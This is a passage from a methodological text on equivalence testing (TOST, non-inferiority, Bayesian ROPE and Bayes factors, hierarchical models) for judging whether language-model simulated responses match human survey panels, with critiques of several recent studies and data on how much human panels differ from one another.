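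Here σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate, and the other number sets the power. It is 1.28 when the true difference is zero, because the test can then fail if the observed difference is too high or too low, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side. When the true difference puts the model above people, nearly all the risk is on the high side, so 0.84 is enough.

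With σ = 25 and δ = 5, a study needs about 430 answers a side if the model matches people exactly. It needs about 860 if the true gap is 2 points, 1,930 if it is 3 and 7,700 if it is 4. The sample size depends on the distance from the true gap to the edge of the margin, so an acceptable but imperfect model takes far more data to approve than a perfect one. The original study, with 400 answers, had about a 76% chance of passing a perfect model but only a 30% chance of passing one that was 3 points too high. Planning for a true difference of zero is therefore optimistic for most real models.

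Model answers are easy to collect in large numbers, but adding more of them narrows the interval only up to a point, because the human data have their own sampling error. With 400 people and unlimited model answers, the 90% interval around a 3-point gap would still extend to 5.1 points.

Comparing treatment effects takes even more data because it involves four averages, each with its own error. In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) recommends TOST as the last step in checking a simulated experiment, typically with a margin of 0.01 for responses on a scale from 0 to 1. One of Yang's worked examples assumes a variance of 0.04. At that variance, a margin of 0.01 would require about 13,700 people in each condition, plus as many simulated answers, even if the simulated effect exactly matched the human one.

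The example uses 100 people and 123 simulated answers per condition, with a wider margin of 0.02, and Yang reports that the model passes with p below 0.01. By Yang's formula, the standard error would be about 0.039, so the 90% interval would extend 0.065 in each direction. Even if the observed difference were zero, the p-value would be about 0.31 and the model would fail. The two other worked examples have the same problem. Yang states the test correctly, and the examples are illustrations without real data, but a reader who copied their sample sizes would run a study too small for any model to pass.

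### Percentages and paired items

TOST works for any target quantity that has a usable standard error. For a difference between two percentages, the standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose 60% of 400 people and 63% of 400 simulated respondents agree with a statement. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, so the model fails the test with a margin of 5 points because the interval extends beyond it. Each yes-or-no answer provides little information, so the test needs many of them. When opinion is evenly split, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,700 answers from each group for 80% power, even if the model matches people's rate of agreement exactly.

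A margin in percentage points makes little sense for rare answers. If 3% of people choose some option, a model that never chose it would still fall within a 5-point margin. A margin on the ratio, like the one for drugs, avoids this problem, but researchers then need a lot of data to estimate the ratio precisely.

The AI and people often work on the same items, such as documents to label. The researcher should then take the difference between their results on each item and test the average of these differences. Some items are harder than others for everyone, and taking differences item by item cancels out that variation.

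For example, suppose a person and a model each label 500 texts whose correct labels are known. Both are right on 400 texts and both are wrong on 30. Only the person is right on 40, and only the model is right on the remaining 30. The person's accuracy is therefore 88% and the model's is 86%. If the results are analyzed as two unrelated samples, the 90% interval for the model's accuracy minus the person's is −5.5 to 1.5 points, which fails the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. A paired analysis ignores the 430 texts that both got right or both got wrong, and gives an interval of −4.7 to 0.7 points, which passes.

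A bootstrap works for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula. The researcher draws a new set of items at random from the data, with replacement, recalculates the difference, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 90% of the results as the interval. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* combines this with pairing, so each redrawn set contains the same questions under both settings.

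### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test keeps only the "too low" half of TOST. The null hypothesis is that the AI is worse than people by at least the margin, and the AI passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference is above −δ, with no limit on the upper end. If a model labelled texts more accurately than people, with an interval from 2 to 8 points in its favour, it would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points but pass a non-inferiority test with the same margin.

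Dropping one of the tests also saves some data. In the invented example, a non-inferiority test would need about 310 answers per side for 80% power at a true difference of zero, while TOST needs 430. But the researcher has to choose between them in advance, based on whether the target quantity has a direction that counts as better, as accuracy does but an average opinion doesn't, and not on the saving. Someone who planned an equivalence test and switched to non-inferiority after seeing the model score high would be dropping the one-sided test that the model was about to fail.

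### When many items must all pass

To claim that a model matches people on every question in a survey, a researcher can run an equivalence test on each question at the 5% level. If the claim requires every test to pass, the tests need no correction for multiple testing. The reasoning is the same as for the two halves of TOST. If the model is outside the margin on even one question, the claim is false, and the researcher would make it only if that question passed its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

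With 430 answers a side, even a perfect model has only an 80% chance of passing on each question. If there are 24 questions and their results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is about half a percent. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 900 answers a side, and more if the model differs slightly from people on some questions.

Yuan An (2026) ran a test with this structure in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*. The study started from 1,071 expert-vetted multiple-choice math questions for the SAT, the American college admission exam. Two small language models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote a matching set of new questions from textbook passages. The same two models then scored all three sets from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria, such as factual accuracy and whether the wrong answers were plausible.

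The study compared three pairs of question sets: Gemini's and the originals, GPT's and the originals, and Gemini's and GPT's. A criterion counted as equivalent only if all three pairs passed with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. The study defined "strict similarity" as equivalence on all 24 criteria and "practical similarity" as equivalence on at least 19. It ran the analysis on matched questions and again on the whole sets.

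| Model acting as judge | Criteria equivalent, matched questions | Criteria equivalent, whole sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| GPT | 11 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The generated questions therefore never met either standard. Eight criteria passed in all four analyses: factual accuracy, a correct answer key, clear options, no duplicate options, a single defensible answer, resistance to guessing, a match with the stated branch of mathematics, and consistent difficulty. Ten failed in all four, including skill depth, plausible wrong answers, cognitive engagement and overall quality. Results for the other six depended on the judge or the analysis. The study also grouped the 24 criteria into six categories and tested the average score for each. Two categories passed in three of the analyses, and three passed in the fourth.

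On five of the ten criteria that always failed the equivalence test, both generated sets scored at least as high as the original questions with both judges, so failing did not necessarily mean that the AI's questions were worse. The abstract describes "persistent gaps" in skill depth, cognitive engagement and difficulty, but skill depth is one of those five. With GPT as judge, the originals averaged 3.22 on it and the generated sets 3.37 and 3.32. Only two of the ten, skill alignment and skill isolation, had lower scores for both generated sets with both judges. A non-inferiority test would be more useful to a teacher who wants to know whether the questions are good enough.

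Including the comparison between the two AI models also made the standard harder to meet. The printed effect sizes suggest that in three of the seven cases where a category failed on matched questions, both generated sets were close enough to the originals but too far from each other. That difference matters for whether the three sets are interchangeable, but not for whether either model writes questions like the SAT's.

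Some of the failures have other explanations. Gemini marked the original questions down for unsupported claims, probably because some of them referred to graphs that were lost when the text was extracted. More seriously, no person rated any of the questions. The study acknowledges that the two language models used as judges may share blind spots, and that AI also helped write the criteria. The passes and failures therefore reflect only how these models score exam questions, and students or examiners might score them differently.

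The "practical" standard also has a statistical weakness. Because it lets some criteria fail, its overall error rate can exceed 5%. Suppose 18 criteria were truly equivalent and sure to pass, and the other six sat exactly on the edge of the margin, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the six were independent, at least one would pass about 26% of the time, and the set would wrongly qualify. This didn't affect the result here, since no analysis passed more than 12 criteria, but a study that passed exactly 19 would have been weaker evidence than it appeared.

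### Where the margin comes from

TOST limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence within the margin the researcher chooses. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) notes that the analyst must therefore commit to a margin that may be hard to defend in order to get a formal guarantee. The paper also asks whether equivalence should be assessed by hypothesis testing at all.

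The most defensible margins are based on how the result will be used. Suppose a health agency runs an information campaign wherever average confidence in a vaccine is below 50 on a 100-point scale. In regions where it expects averages above 60, an error of less than 10 points would not change its decision, so 10 is a reasonable margin. In a region where it expects 52, the margin would have to be under 2. The same purpose can therefore justify quite different margins for the same model and question.

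Lindley's (1998) *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, a response to Berger and Hsu, went further and argued that judging equivalence is a decision, not purely a problem of inference. In a decision analysis, the agency would assign one loss to using a bad model and another to surveying people unnecessarily, then choose the option with the lower expected loss. Lindley found that the results could differ seriously from those of significance tests. The approach suits an agency that knows its own losses. It is harder to apply to a published study, because readers will use the model for many purposes. A stated margin and an interval are probably more useful to them.

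**Convention.** Many researchers borrow a threshold from their field. An chose 0.2 standard deviations because a convention that goes back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen treats smaller differences as trivial. In the invented data set, that is 5 points, the margin used here. Using a convention makes studies comparable and stops researchers from tailoring the margin to their results. But a difference that is small in Cohen's sense can still matter for some purposes.

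Margins in standard deviations also grow when the measurements get noisier. If inattentive respondents raised the standard deviation from 25 to 35, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would grow from 5 points to 7. The exam questions, by contrast, had narrow margins because most scores were close to 5 and varied little. With GPT as judge, grammar and fluency failed the equivalence test even though the averages were 4.90 for the original questions and 4.98 for both generated sets. Hardly anyone would care about a difference of 0.08 on a five-point scale, particularly one in the AI's favour.

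An also rejected a margin of 0.1 standard deviations because it would need impractically large samples. With independent sets, that margin would require about 1,700 questions in each, more than the question bank contained. The shortage of questions is a good reason to expect an inconclusive result, but it doesn't make a difference of 0.2 negligible. If the available data can't support the margin that a purpose requires, the researcher should say so rather than widen the margin.

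Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) used a looser convention in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*. They compared how well a small language model and the larger GPT-4o mini adjusted audio to suit requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated the results on a five-point scale. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, a nonsignificant difference (p = 0.095) with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. Because that interval lies within the equivalence margin of 0.25, the small model passed the test.

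Stylianou and colleagues deserve credit for running the test rather than stopping at the nonsignificant difference. They call their margin of 0.25 conservative because a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have allowed 0.44, but that rule is very permissive. In the invented data set it would allow 12.5 points, more than the range of the six human panels. Their margin is about 0.28 standard deviations, close to the 0.3 that An rejected as too lenient. The small model passed with it but would have failed with An's margin of 0.2 standard deviations, so choosing between two reasonable-sounding conventions can change the result.

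Yang suggests margins of 0.01, or 0.05 for standardised effects, without giving a reason, and the margins in the worked examples are at least twice as wide. The limits for generic drugs are also a convention, but a regulator sets them, and a company cannot loosen them for a disappointing product. No regulator appears to set margins for comparisons between AI and people. Researchers could also base a margin on how much human panels differ from one another, as a later section explains.

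A margin can depend on the results even when the researcher describes it as fixed in advance. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten AI systems' answers to 62 questions against reference answers by experts. Eight of the systems deviated from the reference answers by similar amounts, from 77.6% to 80.5%. Aledhari and colleagues used TOST with a margin of 5 percentage points to show that these eight were equivalent to one another, and all 28 pairs passed.

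They describe the 5-point margin as pre-specified, and justify it as small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 points between these eight systems and the two best ones. But they found that gap in the same study, so although they may have chosen the margin beforehand, this justification can only have come afterwards. It also doesn't show that 5 points is negligible to users, since a difference can be much smaller than another one and still matter.

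The paper's check with other margins is good practice. With a margin of 3 points, 24 of the 28 pairs passed, so the conclusion that most of these systems are close together does not depend on the choice of 5. However, the paper describes an unpaired test, and the confidence intervals it prints for the individual systems are too wide for any pair to have passed such a test with a margin of 3. A paired test could explain the results, because the eight systems' scores rose and fell together from question to question, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.95.

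This study and the audio study compared AI systems with each other, and equivalence between two systems does not establish that either is equivalent to people. If one model is within 5 points of people and a second is within 5 points of the first, the second could be almost 10 points from people.

In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson (2018) consider hypothetical scenarios in which someone sets the margin after seeing the data, or in which others dispute it, and review clinical trials with potential problems of this kind. A margin that is too small leaves the test with little power, one that is too large makes the claim meaningless, and it remains unclear how much bias a late choice introduces. Campbell and Gustafson are sympathetic to this difficulty and don't treat every late margin as worthless. They want to start a discussion about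 what is acceptable.

A researcher who picks the smallest margin the data can meet will always find equivalence. The invented study with 40 answers a side had a 90% interval from −6.3 to 12.3, so it would "establish equivalence" with a margin of 12.4. Less blatant choices, such as moving the margin from 5 to 6 after seeing an interval that ends at 5.9, are more worrying because they are harder to spot.

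A margin chosen after the results are in does less harm if someone else sets it without reference to them. A reader who needs the model to be within 8 points of people can look at the interval from 0.1 to 5.9 and conclude that it is, whatever margin the researcher chose. Researchers who had no defensible margin in advance can serve such readers by reporting the 90% interval and leaving out the word "equivalent". They can also report the end of the interval furthest from zero as a bound on the size of the difference, which is 5.9 points with 400 answers a side or 3.9 with 4,000. Such a bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, and reporting it does not imply that a difference of that size is negligible.

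## Regions of practical equivalence and other Bayesian tests

Two one-sided tests limit how often a researcher wrongly declares a model equivalent to people. They don't give the probability that the difference between the model and people is within the margin, which many readers want to know. A Bayesian analysis can give that probability, but the researcher has to specify how plausible each possible difference was before the data came in.

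### From prior to posterior

Those starting probabilities make up the prior distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible difference by how probable the data would be if that difference were the true one, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled values make up the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each difference is given the data.

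The simplest prior is flat and treats all differences as equally plausible. In the invented data set, with a gap of 3 points and 400 answers on each side, a flat prior gives a bell-shaped posterior centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1.77. The probability that the model is within 5 points of people is the share of the posterior between −5 and 5, about 87%.

The 95% highest-density interval (HDI) is the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior. Here it runs from −0.5 to 6.5, the same limits as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies inside the HDI. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

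A less neutral prior can change the conclusion. Suppose a researcher expects the model to be much like people and uses a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The same data then give an HDI of −0.9 to 4.3, which lies within 5 points of zero. But the HDI of the prior alone, −3.9 to 3.9, also lies within that range, so this researcher would have found the model equivalent without any data.

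### Kruschke's decision rule

*Bayesian Estimation Supersedes the t Test* (Kruschke, 2013) promoted a rule that can accept a null value as well as reject it. The researcher defines a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range of differences around zero that are too small to matter. The researcher accepts equivalence if the 95% highest density interval (HDI) lies entirely inside the region, rejects equivalence if the interval lies entirely outside it, and otherwise withholds judgment.

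The table applies the rule to the invented data with a flat prior and a region of ±5 points.

| Answers on each side | Observed gap | 95% HDI | Probability of being within 5 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | −8.0 to 14.0 | 0.56 | Undecided |
| 400 | 3 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 0.87 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 0.96 | Undecided |
| 4,000 | 3 | 1.9 to 4.1 | above 0.99 | Accept |
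| 4,000 | 7 | 5.9 to 8.1 | below 0.01 | Reject |

In the fourth row, the researcher accepts equivalence even though zero is outside the HDI, just as a model can pass TOST and still differ significantly from people.

In 2018, Kruschke suggested a default region of 0.1 standard deviations on either side of zero, half of what Cohen called a small effect. In the example, that would be ±2.5 points, half the margin used so far. With 4,000 answers a side, the HDI of 1.9 to 4.1 would lie partly outside this narrower region, so the verdict would change from "accept" to "undecided".

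Kruschke offers the default of a tenth of a standard deviation only for cases where nobody can say what a difference would mean in practice. On an IQ test, that is 1.5 points, and he cites a study of 90 countries in which one extra IQ point among the most able people was associated with $468 more in economic output per person. He also rejects basing the region on the smallest difference that a study's sample can reliably detect, because that would give small studies wide regions.

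Margins stated in standard deviations also have a technical problem. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, point out that a frequentist test is invalid if its margin depends on the standard deviation observed in the same data, because a hypothesis can't be defined by the data used to test it. Researchers can avoid this by taking the standard deviation from earlier studies or by stating the margin in points.

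Kruschke prefers that researchers avoid accept-or-reject verdicts where possible, because a verdict hides the size of the difference and the uncertainty of the estimate. In a textbook passage quoted in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, he suggests that in close cases they report how much of the posterior falls within regions of different widths. With 400 answers per side, the posterior probability that the difference lies within the region is 0.39 for ±2.5 points, 0.71 for ±4, 0.87 for ±5 and 0.96 for ±6.

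### How the rule compares with the probability and with TOST

With 1,000 answers a side, the probability that the model is within 5 points of people is 0.96. The HDI rule is still inconclusive, because it requires the central 95% of the posterior to fit inside the region and that interval ends at 5.2. The interval passes 5 because 3.7% of the posterior lies above 5, more than the 2.5% it leaves out on each side. Almost none lies below −5, so more than 95% of the posterior is inside the region.

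*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) proposes reporting the probability directly and declaring equivalence when it passes a threshold such as 0.95. This seems closer to what users of a simulation need. An agency willing to accept a 5% risk of using a bad model has no reason to care whether that risk is all on one side. But the interval has the advantage of showing how bad the error could be.

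With a flat prior and a reasonably large sample, TOST at the 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% HDI lies inside the region. Requiring the 95% HDI to lie inside the region is stricter, and corresponds to TOST at the 2.5% level. This 95% HDI rule and TOST at the 5% level disagree only in borderline cases. For a 3-point gap, studies with between about 850 and 1,200 answers a side pass TOST but not the HDI rule. If the model matches people exactly, 80% power requires about 525 answers a side under the HDI rule and 430 under TOST.

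The probability rule falls between the HDI rule and TOST in strictness. When the observed gap is near zero, both tails of the posterior count against the model, and requiring a probability of 0.95 is as strict as the HDI rule. When the gap is close to one edge of the margin, only one tail matters, and the requirement is about as strict as TOST's.

The HDI rule can give different conclusions from the same data depending on the scale used, a flaw that affects percentages more than averages. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, imagine a hamster that has been trained to detect unsafe cheese and is right 32 times out of 47. Its owners agree to count a success rate of 47% to 53% as guessing. The HDI for the success rate is 54% to 80%, so they reject guessing. If they express the same results as odds (the chance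 of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), the HDI runs from 1.02 to 3.61. This overlaps the guessing region, which now ends at 1.13, so they have to withhold judgment.

Converting percentages to odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so a different 95% range becomes the narrowest, which can change the test's verdict. This could affect a researcher comparing an AI's win rate or the share of simulated respondents who agree with a statement. Converting a 0 to 100 scale to a 0 to 1 scale doesn't cause this problem, because it stretches everything equally. Etz and colleagues recommend instead using an interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, because its position relative to the region stays the same on every scale. They also note that the flaw can only move a verdict to or from "undecided", not turn an acceptance into a rejection.

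### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, can test equivalence in two ways.

A point-null Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that the true difference is exactly zero with an alternative that spreads probability over many possible differences. An interval-null Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that the true difference is inside the margin with the hypothesis that it is outside. This second factor equals the odds of equivalence after seeing the data divided by the odds before.

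The next table gives both for an observed gap of 3 points. Numbers above 1 favour the null. The broad prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the narrow prior has a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Answers on each side | Exactly zero, broad prior | Exactly zero, narrow prior | Within 5 points, broad prior | Within 5 points, narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
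| 40 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 37 | 5.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0.000006 | 31,000 | 3,800 |

With 4,000 answers each from the model and from people, the point-null Bayes factor gives overwhelming evidence that the two differ, and the interval-null Bayes factor gives overwhelming evidence that they differ by less than 5 points. Both results are correct, but requiring an exact match is too strict, so the interval-null Bayes factor is the relevant one for a claim of equivalence.

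The prior affects the interval-null Bayes factor much more than the posterior probability of equivalence. With 400 answers a side, the Bayes factor is 37 with a broad prior and 5.3 with a narrow one, while the posterior probability that the difference is within 5 points is 0.87 and 0.92 respectively. The Bayes factors differ because they measure the change from the prior odds, and the broad prior gives equivalence only a 16% chance at the start, compared with 68% for the narrow prior. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) lists this sensitivity to the prior as a disadvantage of Bayes factors compared with estimating the difference and using a ROPE.

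The same Bayes factor threshold therefore sets a different standard of evidence depending on the prior. Researchers often use 3 or 10, but a 95% probability of equivalence requires a Bayes factor of about 100 with the broad prior and only about 9 with the narrow one.

This can be misleading, as in the study with 40 answers a side. With the broad prior, its Bayes factor of 7.3 looks like respectable evidence of equivalence, but the probability that the model is within 5 points of people is only 0.58. If the model were 5 points too high, a study of this size would still produce a Bayes factor above 3 about 63% of the time.

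### Which method works best in simulations

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions about equivalence*, compared TOST at the 5% level, Kruschke's rule with a 95% HDI, and interval-null Bayes factors with thresholds of 3 and 10. They simulated pairs of groups with known true differences and counted how often each method declared equivalence. Bayes factors detected equivalence most often in small samples. TOST and Kruschke's rule generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful, even with margins of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. Linde and colleagues recommended relying more on Bayes factors.

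That advantage came with many false positives. With a margin of 0.1 and a common prior, both Bayes factor thresholds wrongly declared equivalence more than 60% of the time in some cases. The usual HDI rule has a false positive rate well below 5%. Linde and colleagues considered a rate near 50% desirable when the true difference is exactly at the margin, because a method that weights both kinds of error equally should declare equivalence about half the time there. This standard is reasonable if the two errors are equally serious, but it is a poor one for replacing human subjects with a model, where the person making the claim should have to provide the evidence.

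Campbell and Gustafson reran the comparison after adjusting the Bayesian methods so that each had the same maximum false positive rate. They used groups of 50 to 500, margins of 0.1 to 0.3, true differences from 0 to 0.5 and three priors, with 25,000 simulated data sets for each combination. To keep false positives at 5%, the Bayes factor threshold had to range from 4 to 196, and the HDI had to cover from 34% to 94% of the posterior. Once adjusted, the two Bayesian methods had almost the same power, whichever prior they used.

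The Bayesian tests also matched a frequentist test, called the "optimal test", that has more power than TOST in small samples. In the invented example with 100 answers a side and a margin of 5 points, TOST can never show equivalence, but the optimal test does if the observed gap is below about 0.6 points. Campbell and Gustafson recommend the optimal test for very small studies, and otherwise think researchers should use whichever method they can calibrate and explain.

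Linde and colleagues (2024) replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods. They have a point, since few researchers would use a 91.3% interval or a Bayes factor threshold of 58.1, as one simulated scenario required. But their argument also counts against their own recommendation, because if researchers keep using thresholds of 3 and 10, readers have to worry about the false positive rates at those thresholds.

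Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, criticised the original comparison for grouping "undecided" with "not equivalent", and reran it with three separate outcomes. Interval-null Bayes factors were undecided more often when the groups differed than when they were equivalent, which biased the method towards equivalence. Changing the thresholds by the same amount on both sides didn't remove the bias. The HDI rule, and the same rule applied to confidence intervals, did not have it. They reported a similar bias in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024). The bias is a good reason to prefer the HDI or confidence-interval rule in a study that might find a model either like or unlike people.

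### Comparing the model with several human panels

So far the model has faced only the panel that averaged 54. A hierarchical model can use all six panels, which averaged from 50 to 60, and estimate how far the language model is from the average human panel. It has three parts:

- The panels' true means vary around an overall human mean, μ, with a standard deviation of τ (tau), the between-panel heterogeneity.
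- Each panel's observed mean differs from its true mean by sampling error, here with a standard error of 1.25.
- The language model's observed mean differs from its true mean, M, by sampling error of the same size.

The target quantity is D = M − μ. With flat priors on M and μ, the posterior for D is centred on 57 − 55 = 2 points. If τ were known, its standard deviation would be

√(1.25² + (τ² + 1.25²)/6)

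For a τ of 3.5, this is about 2.0. Even with unlimited answers from the same six sources, the standard deviation would be 3.5/√6, or about 1.4, so more precision eventually requires adding panels instead of people.

In practice τ is unknown and needs its own prior. The table shows the results for all six panels and for a study that had only the panels with means of 52, 56 and 60. Those three panels average 56, 1 point below the language model. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, so a scale of 1 means that τ is probably below 2 points, and a scale of 5 means that it is probably below 10.

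| Prior for τ | Six panels: probability that D is within 5 points | Verdict | Three panels: probability that D is within 5 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (panels do not differ) | 0.99 | Accept | above 0.99 | Accept |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.97 | Undecided | 0.98 | Accept |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 0.91 | Undecided | 0.87 | Undecided |
| Flat | 0.88 | Undecided | 0.62 | Undecided |

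The first row shows the result of pooling everyone into one sample and ignoring which panel they came from. Pooling leads to acceptance in both studies, but it is wrong because the panels clearly differ by more than sampling error.

The other three priors give fairly similar probabilities with six panels, but with three panels the probability ranges from 0.62 to 0.98. Three panel means provide little information about how much panels vary in general, so the result depends heavily on the prior. The flat prior is not a safe choice here because it leaves about a one-in-five chance that τ is above 20 points, which is hard to believe on a scale from 0 to 100. The prior with a scale of 1 errs in the other direction by assuming that panels nearly agree. A scale of 5 is easier to defend, but it would be better to base the prior on data about how much panels differed on similar questions in the past.

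The prior for D matters as well. The researcher who expected D to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, would accept equivalence in the six-panel study whatever the prior for τ. Anyone who uses an informative prior for D should therefore also show the verdict under a flat one. If they have only a few panels, they should also show how the verdict changes with the prior for τ.

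## How far human panels differ from one another

The examples so far used a 5-point margin set by convention. Measured differences between human panels would give the margin a firmer basis, since it would be odd to fail a model that differs from one human panel only as much as another human panel does.

How far human panels differ from one another depends on whether levels or effects are being compared. A level is an average answer or the percentage of people choosing an option, and an effect is a difference between experimental conditions. A panel of unusually trusting people will have a high level of trust, but a message might still raise their trust by the same amount as anyone else's.

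### Levels: the same questions on different panels

In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each in the summer of 2021. Three samples came from probability-based panels, whose organisers pick home addresses at random and invite the residents to join. The other three came from opt-in sources, where people sign themselves up, often for rewards. They weighted all six samples in the same way and compared them with official statistics on 28 topics, such as work, health and housing. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

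A margin based on human differences requires the distances between samples, which can be calculated from the errors the appendix lists for each sample on each answer. If we take one answer per topic (the most common one, or "yes" where the appendix lists only that), the highest and lowest of the six samples are typically about 9 points apart, and the standard deviation across samples is about 3.5 points. The three probability-based panels typically span about 3 points, and the three opt-in samples about 4. With samples this large, sampling error accounts for only 1 or 2 points of each span.

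So most of the spread is between the two types of recruitment. For example, about 24% of American adults live in a household with one car. The estimates from the probability-based panels were 26% or 27%, while all three opt-in samples gave 39%. A researcher with only the opt-in samples would see three human panels agree almost exactly, and might set a very narrow margin around an estimate that is about 15 points too high.

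The spread also varies widely by question. Estimates of the share of adults in households that received food stamps ranged from 14% to 30%, while estimates of Joe Biden's share of the 2020 vote ranged from 50% to 53%. The Biden estimates agree partly because Mercer and Lau weighted every sample to match the country's party affiliations.

An earlier Pew comparison included more opinion questions. In *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*, Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues (2016) put 56 questions to nine opt-in samples of about 1,000 people each, and most of the same questions to Pew's probability-based panel. The share of people who had never married differed by only 4.4 points between the highest and lowest samples, about what sampling error alone would produce. The share who knew that Republicans controlled both houses of Congress ranged from 52% to 78%.

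Results for opinions were not consistently more or less variable across samples than results for facts. On whether government should do more to solve problems, samples differed from the overall average of 54% by 1.9 points on average, compared with about 1.3 points expected from sampling error alone. The differences were much larger among Republicans, 64% of whom said government was doing too much in one sample and 82% in another. Rankings were more stable than percentages. Kennedy and colleagues asked about 11 interests, such as gardening and hip-hop, with "none of the above" as a twelfth option. All ten samples agreed on which option was more popular in 48 of the 66 pairs of options.

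*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, on a subject where AI researchers often need a human baseline. In late 2024, 1,099 people recruited through the polling company Ipsos and its partners and 1,510 people recruited through Prolific took the same survey about AI. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. When asked how much of a mind AI systems have, the Ipsos sample gave an average rating of 46 out of 100 and the Prolific sample gave 41, so two human samples differed by the full 5-point margin used in the invented example.

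Pauketat and colleagues also report that 82% of the survey's items differed significantly, though that share depends partly on the number of respondents.

### Effects: the same experiment on different panels

Effects differ between panels only if the people in them respond differently to the treatment. Several studies suggest that these differences are often small. Coppock and McClellan (2019) repeated earlier survey experiments on Lucid, a marketplace for opt-in respondents, and found effects very similar to the originals. They warn that success with one set of experiments does not guarantee success with the next. *Generalizing toward nonrespondents* reports broadly similar effects for people who are eager to take surveys and those who are reluctant.

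*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), the best-known large test of how human panels differ, repeated 28 published psychology experiments using 125 samples with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Each experiment ran in about half of the samples. Effects varied significantly across samples in 11 of the 28 experiments, mostly those with large average effects. The between-panel heterogeneity, τ, was above 0.20 for only one effect and around 0.10 for eight others.

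These values are small in absolute terms, but so are many psychological effects. The median effect in the replications was 0.15 standard deviations. If an effect of that size had a τ of 0.10 standard deviations, the true effect would point the other way in about 7% of samples. On the invented 0 to 100 scale, that effect would average 3.75 points with a τ of 2.5, while the panels' average answers have a τ of about 3.5. Effects may therefore vary a little less than average answers in points, but far more in proportion to their size.

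Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared three reasons why studies of the same hypothesis disagree. They estimated population heterogeneity (differences between the people sampled) from 70 multi-lab replications. They estimated design heterogeneity (differences between experiments testing the same hypothesis) from 11 groups of studies, and analytical heterogeneity (differences between analyses of the same data) from five projects, each involving several teams. Population heterogeneity was relatively small, while the other two were at least as large as sampling error. They urge caution because the estimates are uncertain and based on few studies.

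Comparisons between AI and people should use the same materials and the same analysis for both. Otherwise, a difference in wording or statistical method could look like a difference between the model and people. A margin taken from human studies with different designs would also be too wide for a model that received exactly the same experiment as its human panel.

In *Exposing omitted moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2024) report five preregistered studies on ten online panels and one in-person sample, with over 11,000 people in total. Effects differed substantially across the samples. Differences in how attentive people were, how well they reasoned, how much they knew and how much experience they had explained much of this variation. These traits matter for many text-based treatments, because a message can't influence someone who hasn't read or understood it.

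*Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, a letter by Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson about the Holzmeister paper, argues that any estimate of population heterogeneity depends on which populations the researcher samples. Multi-lab replications draw mostly on Western countries, and collaborating laboratories may recruit similar people. The online study deliberately chose panels that differed. It also chose effects that earlier research had found to be large, and larger effects tend to vary more between samples than effects that are near zero everywhere.

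Sample size may also contribute to the disagreement. In a laboratory study with 50 people in each condition, the standard error of an effect is about 0.2 standard deviations. Adding a τ of 0.1 increases the total uncertainty by only 12%, so differences between populations seem minor. With 2,000 people in each condition, the standard error falls to about 0.03, so a τ of 0.1 is about three times the standard error.

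The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Most studies that compare AI with people recruit online, so the results from varied online panels are probably a better guide for these studies, particularly if the effect is large or depends on careful reading. The multi-lab results are more relevant for a small effect tested on similar groups of students.

### Correlation ceilings

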